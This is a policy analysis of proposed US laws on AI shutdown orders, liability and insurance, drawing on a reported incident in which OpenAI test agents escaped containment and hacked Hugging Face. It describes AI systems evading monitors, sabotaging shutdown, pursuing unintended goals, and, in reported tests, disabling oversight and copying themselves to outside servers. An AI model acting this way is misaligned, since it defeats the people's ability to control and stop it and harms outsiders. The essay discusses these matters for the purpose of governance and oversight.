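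Ordinary data-breach laws would not be enough, though. They mainly protect the customers of the breached company, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. A useful law would require developers to protect outsiders from the systems they are testing.

Security rules also have to work if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable. OpenAI plans to spend much more computing power on monitoring what its models write as they reason. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that humans could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable solution. Fixed limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on understanding its reasoning.

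Subramanyam's containment clause could therefore require a developer that switches off safeguards for a test to isolate that test from the internet and stop it as soon as an agent gets out. Someone outside the testing team would decide when it could restart. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to stop by June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

To deal with another group like GTG-1002, the bill would need a separate duty to look for customers who are running attacks and to warn their targets, as Anthropic did voluntarily. Neither duty would stop a group running an open-weight model on its own computers. The law would have to counter that group by helping hospitals, utilities and companies like Hugging Face defend themselves.

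## Shutdown requirements and emergency orders

Two bills in Congress would let federal officials order an AI system shut down, for example when it is helping an attacker or has escaped from a test. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, but it sets out in more detail when officials may issue an order and how a company can challenge one. Neither bill was law in June 2026, when officials wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so they used export controls.

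### California's full-shutdown clause

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained an early version of the shutdown requirement. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative they controlled. Because the duty began before training, it would have applied to models that never left the company.

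Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model under the developer's control after open-weight developers complained that they could not shut down copies running on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to describe when they would shut a model down and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill gave no official the power to order an emergency shutdown, so the developer would normally have decided when to shut a model down. SB 53, which California passed a year later, dropped the shutdown requirement.

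### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack gave them a striking example, but they had already drafted the bill. The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. That date counts against the concerns, described in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

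The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. This is close to the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If rents fell by a third, the same training would cost about $93 million and the model could fall outside the bill.

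To be covered, a company must also offer the technology to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year.

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

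- stop a model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the model down.

CISA would have to consider adding milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The companies would operate all these controls themselves. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the government would not get its own switch or direct access to the companies' servers.

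The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Any of the following would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
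- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Sabotage, concealment and unintended goals count as incidents even if nobody is hurt, so officials could act early against a loss of control. But the category of unintended goals, like the Hawley-Blumenthal definition of a loss-of-control scenario, is broad enough to cover trivial deviations. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

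The bill's terms fit misuse less well. Suppose a user tricks a model into helping him make a toxin that kills 20 people. This could count as unintended conduct because the developer did not intend the model to help, but lawyers might argue that the user, not the model, caused the deaths. If police instead arrested him before he released the toxin, DHS would have to rely on a broad reading of "loss-of-control scenario" that included any model pursuing a criminal's goal against its developer's wishes. The developer could still suspend his account, since the bill requires it to be able to do so.

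The company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's parameters and operating records, and notify users where possible. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

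Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The higher penalty would quickly ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, a serious expense but perhaps one the company could bear for a week while it argued with the government.

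### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Its general definition of catastrophic risk applies here, so the Secretary could act over either misuse or loss of control if the possible harm were large enough.

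The word "present" may weaken the requirement of imminence. If a model can already deceive its monitors, there may be a present risk of a disaster that would take years to happen. That reading would help officials act on a slow loss of control, but it would also give them power over many models whose dangers are still remote. A court might require something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

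The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to describe the problem "with reasonable particularity" and specify what would end the restrictions.

If the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, the company has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the company the information behind it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, or sooner if the hearing ends early. If the Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order on April 14, that order lasts 90 days, until July 13. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at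 the time.

Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a company might lose 45 days of sales without a judge ever deciding whether the order was justified. A federal district court in Washington could overturn an arbitrary or unlawful final order, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

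| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Duration | No limit in the text | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| Burden of proof | Not specified | On the Secretary at the hearing |
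| First access to a court | Within 60 days of the order | Generally after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; for wilful violations, also 10 years in prison |

The prison term may matter more than the financial penalty to an executive deciding whether to obey. The FRONTIER Act also makes it harder for a company to avoid an order by renaming its model, because an order covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise.

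### If Congress passed both bills

One section of the FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly referred to that section. An order issued outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

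The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section. Suppose an AI agent hides its actions from its monitors and breaks into the control systems of several hospitals. If the Homeland Security Secretary ordered a shutdown because hundreds of patients might die, the company could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue that order. DHS would have a stronger legal case if its order cited the concealment and left out the risk to patients, which would give officials a reason to understate the danger.

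The result might also depend on which bill passed last. Courts can let a newer law override an older one even if the older law requires an express reference, but only if they are convinced that Congress intended the override. Congress could prevent litigation over that question during an emergency by adding a cross-reference, or by combining the shutdown capability in Lieu's bill with the FRONTIER Act's procedure for orders.

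The two bills are in different House committees, which makes the conflict easier to overlook. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress sits in January. He also objects to federal AI standards that would prevent states from going further, as the original version of the FRONTIER Act would.

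### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. A US official confirmed that the department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

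The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that Amazon researchers had found it. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the method revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

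*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the danger quite differently, claiming that the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. A detailed written finding would have helped Anthropic and Congress judge which account was more accurate. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

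The episode shows how quickly a company can switch off a hosted model when it receives a clear order. It is weaker evidence that export law is a good way to prevent misuse. The directive as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider checking users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, a similar order might leave every American user connected.

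The directive would have been even less useful against a loss of control. Anthropic's American staff could have kept using and training the models, because it regulated who could access them, not what they could do. Checking users' nationality would not have stopped an agent already running on the company's servers.

Lieu's office presents the AI Kill Switch Act as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable case. But a demonstration by researchers that caused no deaths and found only minor flaws would probably not be a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act would have allowed action before an attack, but only if Commerce connected the bypass to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That connection would have been difficult to show on Anthropic's account of the facts.

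The FRONTIER Act also might not prevent another such directive. Its exclusivity clause applies only when officials act substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could argue that it was instead keeping an advanced technology away from foreign governments, which is the usual purpose of export controls.

### What a shutdown can and cannot stop

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a shutdown works much the same way for misuse and for loss of control. A criminal loses the model's help, and an unsupervised agent stops taking new actions. Officials don't need to know who was at fault before ordering a shutdown. If they know that one criminal is responsible, suspending that person's account may be enough.

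An emergency order for an open-weight model is most useful before release, because it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's rules on modified models also do not bind someone unconnected to the developer who already has a copy. That Act would allow an order before release if officials could show an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a company that only published a model's parameters and offered no hosted service, unless CISA expanded the definition of who is covered.

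A shutdown also cannot undo earlier damage, such as the theft of passwords or the production of a toxin. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended, so even a perfect kill switch would have helped only if someone had used it in response to the earlier warnings. The duty in Lieu's bill to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it would do little for officials who need to decide within hours.

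In a loss-of-control emergency, a shutdown also depends on the system not interfering. In a statement for Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Such tests do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use, but a company cannot safely assume that a system will comply with a shutdown just because it was trained to.

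The shutdown controls therefore need to be independent of the system, so that people can operate them even if it gives false information about itself. Inspectors could check this by watching a company practice a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act directs CISA to require a "technical capability" and to publish voluntary standards, but it does not explicitly require practice shutdowns. Without practice, a company might discover only during an emergency that half its own research tools stop working when the model does, and hesitate to shut it down.

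If a copy of a model has already reached someone else's server, shutting down the original does not stop the copy. Officials would need help from the server's owner, who might be abroad or unaware that the copy exists. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off certain customers. The rule would have applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a copy can take much less.

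### Models in internal use

Loss of control can begin before a model is released, so officials who can issue emergency orders only for released models may be unable to issue one when they first need it.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can restrict "development, deployment, or internal use", and they apply to every frontier developer, including one with no revenue. An order could, for example, let a company keep selling its current model while forbidding its research agents from changing the training code of the next one.

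The AI Kill Switch Act is much less clear. It covers a company that operates a covered technology, makes "such technology" available to others and earned enough from it in the previous calendar year. If officials apply this test to each model separately, an internal model never qualifies. A new commercial model released in February 2027 might also earn $3 billion that year and not be covered until January 2028.

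That result is so odd that a court might prefer a broader reading, in which a company that qualifies because of its older models has duties for all its expensive ones. The company would then have to be able to shut down its internal models too. But Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties and asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

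The testing exception adds to the doubt because the bill excludes events in structured tests, and OpenAI's agents began their attack during one. The government could argue that the test legally ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. CISA could expand the definitions of covered companies and technology by regulation, but the bill does not give it the same task for the definition of covered incidents.

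Congress could fix both problems in a few lines by covering any model a qualifying company trains and ending the testing exception when a system acts outside its approved environment. Misbehaviour that testers provoke inside a sealed test would still not lead to a government order.

### Abuse of power and the right to object

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a mandated kill switch would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also sees it as a threat to free speech. In 2010 a proposal for emergency government control of the internet, which critics called an internet kill switch, failed partly over similar fears. An order against one AI model would be much narrower, but many people now use these models to find information and to write, so a president who disliked a model's answers could do real damage by shutting it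 down.

Both bills give the decision to an official whom the president can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act does more to limit the danger, because its orders expire and the Secretary must give reasons. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, but the public would see only final orders, in redacted form. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it.

The FRONTIER Act gives companies less early access to a judge than Lieu's bill does. Its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the section itself or to the Secretary's authority. A company that accepted the law but believed the Secretary was punishing it for criticising the president might struggle to qualify. Lieu's bill allows a company to go to court immediately, though the court would have less to review because the bill does not require a detailed written finding.

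A good compromise would leave a provisional order in force but let a judge review it within a week. Restoring a dangerous model might be worse than restoring a safe one a week late. Anthropic objected to the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Thierer also doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to resolve a cyber intrusion, and he worries that companies would do only the legal minimum. The June directive suggests that the shutdown itself can be done within hours. His doubt is more convincing about the earlier steps, because CISA would first have to learn of an incident and understand it. His worry about minimum standards is a reason to keep audits and testing alongside the shutdown power. He is also right that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so neither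 bill would stop an attacker who used one.

### When other services depend on the model

A sudden shutdown can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that businesses could lose an essential service unless they have another model ready. A hospital that schedules operations with AI might manage on paper for a day, but a company whose AI agents run its warehouses might be unable to operate that long without them. An order issued during a wave of attacks could also take away the model that security teams were using to find and fix vulnerabilities.

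The AI Kill Switch Act would make CISA consider backup systems, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary limit an order to certain users or purposes, so hospitals could keep access while a model was closed to the public. Such limits work well for misuse, where the danger depends on who is using the model, but they are riskier for loss of control, because a hospital's copy may have the same dangerous tendency as everyone else's.

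An earlier version of the model is usually a better substitute in that case, if it does not share the fault. Companies would need to keep it ready to run, and customers would need to test their systems with it beforehand. Otherwise, officials will find it harder to order a model's shutdown as the economy comes to depend on it more.

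## Liability and mandatory insurance

An emergency order is useful only if an official notices the danger in time. Under liability law, a developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it even if no official is watching. The Trump administration favors this approach. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law works better than new rules.

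Liability could also give developers a reason to prevent both misuse and loss of control, since it can make them pay for harm whatever the cause. If an AI agent empties a company's bank account, the company loses the same money whether a thief directed the agent or the agent acted without being told to. But victims have to win in court first, and they face different obstacles in misuse cases than in loss-of-control cases.

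### Two bills and a lawsuit

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Murphy says executives could go to prison.

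Six days later Rep. Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Crowell & Moring expect both proposals to be on the new Congress's agenda.

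Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for either bill. Liu reports that LASST seeks no damages, only an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. The suit relies on California's computer-access and unfair competition laws, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and was still contesting it on November 9.

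| | Who could go to court | Against whom | Over what | Standard of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Victims, prosecutors and attorneys general | Whoever runs the agent | Hacking | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Victims, prosecutors and attorneys general | The agent's developer | Hacking | Lack of reasonable safeguards, with reason to know the agent could hack |
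| CLAIM Act (draft) | People harmed by an agent | The agent's developer | Harm the agent causes | None |
| LASST suit (existing California law) | LASST | OpenAI | Access to computers without permission | Knowing access |

LASST may not be able to sue, because the agents hacked Hugging Face rather than LASST. California's computer-access law gives the right to sue to the computer's owner, and a private plaintiff under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that a nonprofit can meet that condition by spending resources to counter an unlawful practice. The case may therefore be decided on LASST's own spending, before a judge considers what the agents did.

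Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Among other things, he wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an order would work much like a licence, but a judge in one state would impose it.

The Hawley-Murphy bill covers both misuse and loss of control quite well when the harm is hacking. A developer could fail to provide reasonable safeguards by letting customers trick a model into attacking someone, or by testing it on a badly isolated network. But helping a user grow a pathogen isn't hacking, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The CLAIM Act may have a similar gap, because a chatbot that only gives advice may not count as an agent. Both proposals came a few months after the Hugging Face attack and fit that kind of incident best.

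### Negligence when a criminal is involved

Most people harmed by an AI system would probably start by claiming negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, they would generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury.

Judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose isolating a test network costs $2 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected saving is $10 million, so a company that skipped the precaution was careless. If isolation cost $50 million, the company could argue that skipping it was reasonable.

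Causation is often the hardest part of a misuse case. If a customer tricks a model into helping him poison a town's water, the developer can say that his crime, not its weak filter, caused the deaths. American courts have accepted such arguments. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because the company could not have foreseen that its fertiliser would be used in a bomb.

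A crime doesn't always break the chain of causation between someone's negligence and the resulting harm. If a precaution is meant to guard against crime, as the lock on an apartment building is, a court can hold the person who neglected it responsible. In 2005 a New York jury assigned 68 percent of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, which had kept an underground car park open to the public despite warnings, and 32 percent to the terrorists. The state's highest court later overturned the verdict because the authority, as a public body, was immune.

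An AI developer is in a weaker position than the fertiliser maker was. It tests whether its models can help with weapons and publishes a framework naming the crimes it fears, so it could hardly claim that those crimes were unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to test less, which the Hawley-Murphy bill partly removes by also covering developers who only had "reason to know". Still, LawAI told senators some years ago that existing law "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI", and the outcome of any one case is hard to predict.

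Causation is simpler in a loss of control, because there is no criminal for the developer to blame. OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own test after its staff had seen warning signs. But in many states a stranger can't recover purely financial losses in a negligence suit if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face lost mainly the secrecy of some data and the time its staff spent responding to the attack, so it might recover little even with excellent evidence of carelessness.

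### Computer crime without intent

Federal hacking law lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. The spies who used Claude clearly did, but they are unlikely ever to appear in an American court. OpenAI is easy to find, but the intent requirement would be hard to meet because nobody there meant to break into Hugging Face.

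Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around this. One provision of the hacking law already covers recklessness, and a company that switches off safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks might violate it. This seems optimistic, because the provision punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access itself must still be intentional. The law also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

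Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as quoted by Stanciuc. Weil's warning fits criminal law better than civil law, where a victim with physical injuries could still claim negligence. Prosecutors don't seem eager to test whether anyone is criminally liable. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel says the bureau needs to go after people who create models in order to commit crimes, but he doesn't want to punish a developer whose lawful product a criminal later changed.

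Under Patel's approach, the FBI would be unlikely to pursue a careless developer over either misuse or loss of control. The Hawley-Murphy bill would change that by making the test what safeguards the developer had provided instead of what it intended.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai of Georgia Tech argues that some AI work may qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. The rule goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which the House of Lords held that anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences of its escape.

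An AI agent that breaks out of a sandbox closely fits the legal description of an abnormally dangerous activity. The main difficulty is that the activity must not be in common use. Millions of people use chatbots, so a court might refuse to treat AI in general as abnormally dangerous. Desai thinks lawyers would have a stronger case over a rogue system that most people can't get.

The old rule fits misuse less well. In 1913 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, ruled that the owner of an Australian building did not have to pay for a flood because a stranger had caused it deliberately, by blocking a washbasin and leaving the tap running. The Supreme Court of Alaska reached the opposite result in 1978, after thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft. It held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable, because the risk of an explosion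 was what made storing them dangerous.

An AI developer would cite the washbasin case, and victims would cite the explosives case. Trahan could avoid this argument by stating in her bill whether a developer is liable when a customer orders the AI to commit a crime. If developers are liable, even the company with the best safeguards would have to pay for the harm done by every criminal who got past them. If they aren't, victims would have to prove who gave the AI its orders, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

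Strict liability makes the most sense where nobody can say what reasonable care is. Engineers broadly agree on how to isolate a network, but not on how to make sure an agent won't deceive its supervisors. In a negligence case over such deception, a jury would have to judge methods that specialists don't fully trust. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows most about the model, decides which precautions are worth taking and pays damages if it is wrong. Liu reports that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would leave smaller cases to ordinary law.

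### Product liability and unreleased models

A company that sells a defective product can be liable to people it injures, including people who didn't buy it. Courts have only begun to apply this to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal court let her claim go ahead and ruled that the chatbot app could be a product, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, would put this approach into federal law by letting people sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Businesses that use a system could also be liable for misusing or altering it.

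Product liability could help after some kinds of misuse. For example, if a murderer used an AI model to help poison someone, the victim's family might show that a better filter existed and would have stopped him. The developer could reply that this use was unforeseeable. If the murderer had retrained an open-weight model to drop its refusals, the developer could also argue that the model was no longer the product it had released.

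Product liability law is poorly suited to loss of control inside a company, because it applies to firms that sell or distribute products. People harmed by an unreleased research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would have to rely on negligence, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, or a new law like Trahan's.

Contracts complicate liability claims by an AI provider's customers. Dickinson Wright note that one leading provider's terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hospital that signed those terms may have no claim against the provider if an agent wipes its records, but the terms don't bind a neighbouring hospital that never signed them and is harmed by the same agent.

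### Harm larger than the company

Even a perfect liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is

1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1 billion.

If the developer has $500 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected payment is

1/10,000 × $500 billion = $50 million.

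The company would pay for 5 percent of the expected harm. A safeguard that cost $200 million and removed the danger would save society a net $800 million, but the company would lose $150 million by buying it. A smaller developer with $1 billion in assets would have even less reason to be careful, because its expected payment would be $100,000.

This problem arises whether the harm comes from a terrorist or from the model itself. It is probably more serious for loss of control, because the worst outcomes people fear from it are too large for any court award to compensate.

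### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed collecting the missing money earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm that shows its developer was risking something far worse. In simplified form, the calculation is

punitive damages = expected harm the company would never pay for ÷ chance of a near miss.

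In the example, the company would never pay for $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. If the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $95 billion would cover that gap, since 1 percent of $95 billion is $950 million. The company could then no longer save money by ignoring the larger risk. But if near misses were ten times rarer, the damages would have to be $950 billion, which the company couldn't pay either.

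American courts would resist awards on this scale. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, while Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the victim of an escaped agent had lost $10 million, punitive damages under that guideline would rarely exceed $90 million, about a thousandth of the $95 billion.

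To sue over a near miss, someone must also have been harmed by it. Hugging Face could at least try to sue, but if the police arrest a man before he releases a nerve agent that a chatbot helped him make, nobody has an injury to sue over. The same is true when engineers catch an AI agent just before it leaves the company's network. Congress could deal with both cases through fines instead of lawsuits, though an agency would still have to estimate how close the disaster had been.

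### What insurers will cover

Mandatory insurance would make developers pay something for risk before anything went wrong. If a developer needed $20 billion of cover against an event with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance, the premium would be at least $20 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer at least $10 million a year. In principle, the insurer would lower the premium for filters that block criminal use and for containment of AI agents on the same basis, according to how much each reduced the risk.

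Compulsory insurance would not close the gap between the harm the largest developers could cause and what they could pay. A company with $500 billion in assets can already pay a $20 billion claim. Insurance would change its expected payment only by covering losses above $500 billion, and all the world's reinsurers (the firms that insure insurers) have roughly $700 billion in capital combined. Compulsory insurance would do more for victims of smaller developers, which might otherwise be unable to pay claims.

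Insurers have meanwhile moved to exclude AI from liability coverage. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that covered almost any use of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers adopt, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. A few specialists sell policies for AI that performs badly, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, but these policies don't cover a billion-dollar catastrophe.

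Insurers worry most that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A house fire in Ohio has little bearing on the chance of one in Oregon, so an insurer can spread the risk of fire over many customers. But if ten thousand companies use the same model, they may all be exposed to the same flaw. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered added that different companies' systems may also share vulnerabilities, and that the technology is changing too fast for insurers to price its risks easily.

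Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. They can price hurricane cover with few past examples because they understand the physics, and for misuse they could at least study how often criminals try to get past safeguards. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating how likely an unreleased model is to deceive its developer. A premium for that risk would be largely guesswork, and a cautious insurer might refuse to cover it, which would amount to a ban if insurance were compulsory.

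Some insurance policies still make cover depend on who or what caused an attack. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. If a swarm of AI agents attacked a hospital, investigators might need weeks to find out whether a spy agency had sent them or a test had gone wrong, and the hospital's cover could depend on the answer.

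How much insurers would improve safety is also uncertain. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often do less to reduce risk than their supporters expect. Inspections cost money, and a customer can switch to a rival insurer that asks fewer questions. An AI insurer would also have to hire scarce experts to inspect only a few customers. The auditors that the FRONTIER Act would license might do the inspections instead, but then the safety benefit would come mainly from the audits.

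### The Price-Anderson model

Nuclear power raised the same difficulties in the 1950s. Insurers had almost no loss data and wouldn't offer enough cover for a serious accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now requires the operator of each large reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. These two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

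Every operator pays for an accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. The scheme covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage as well as those caused by mistakes, so victims don't have to wait for investigators to determine the cause.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI liability, proposes adapting nuclear power's liability model to AI. Developers of frontier models would carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Exclusive liability would send every claim to the developer, so victims wouldn't have to work out who else in the supply chain was to blame. Insurance would be compulsory, and Trout expects insurers to monitor developers, model the risks and lobby for stricter regulation, as he argues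 they did in nuclear power. He doesn't present the scheme as a replacement for regulation.

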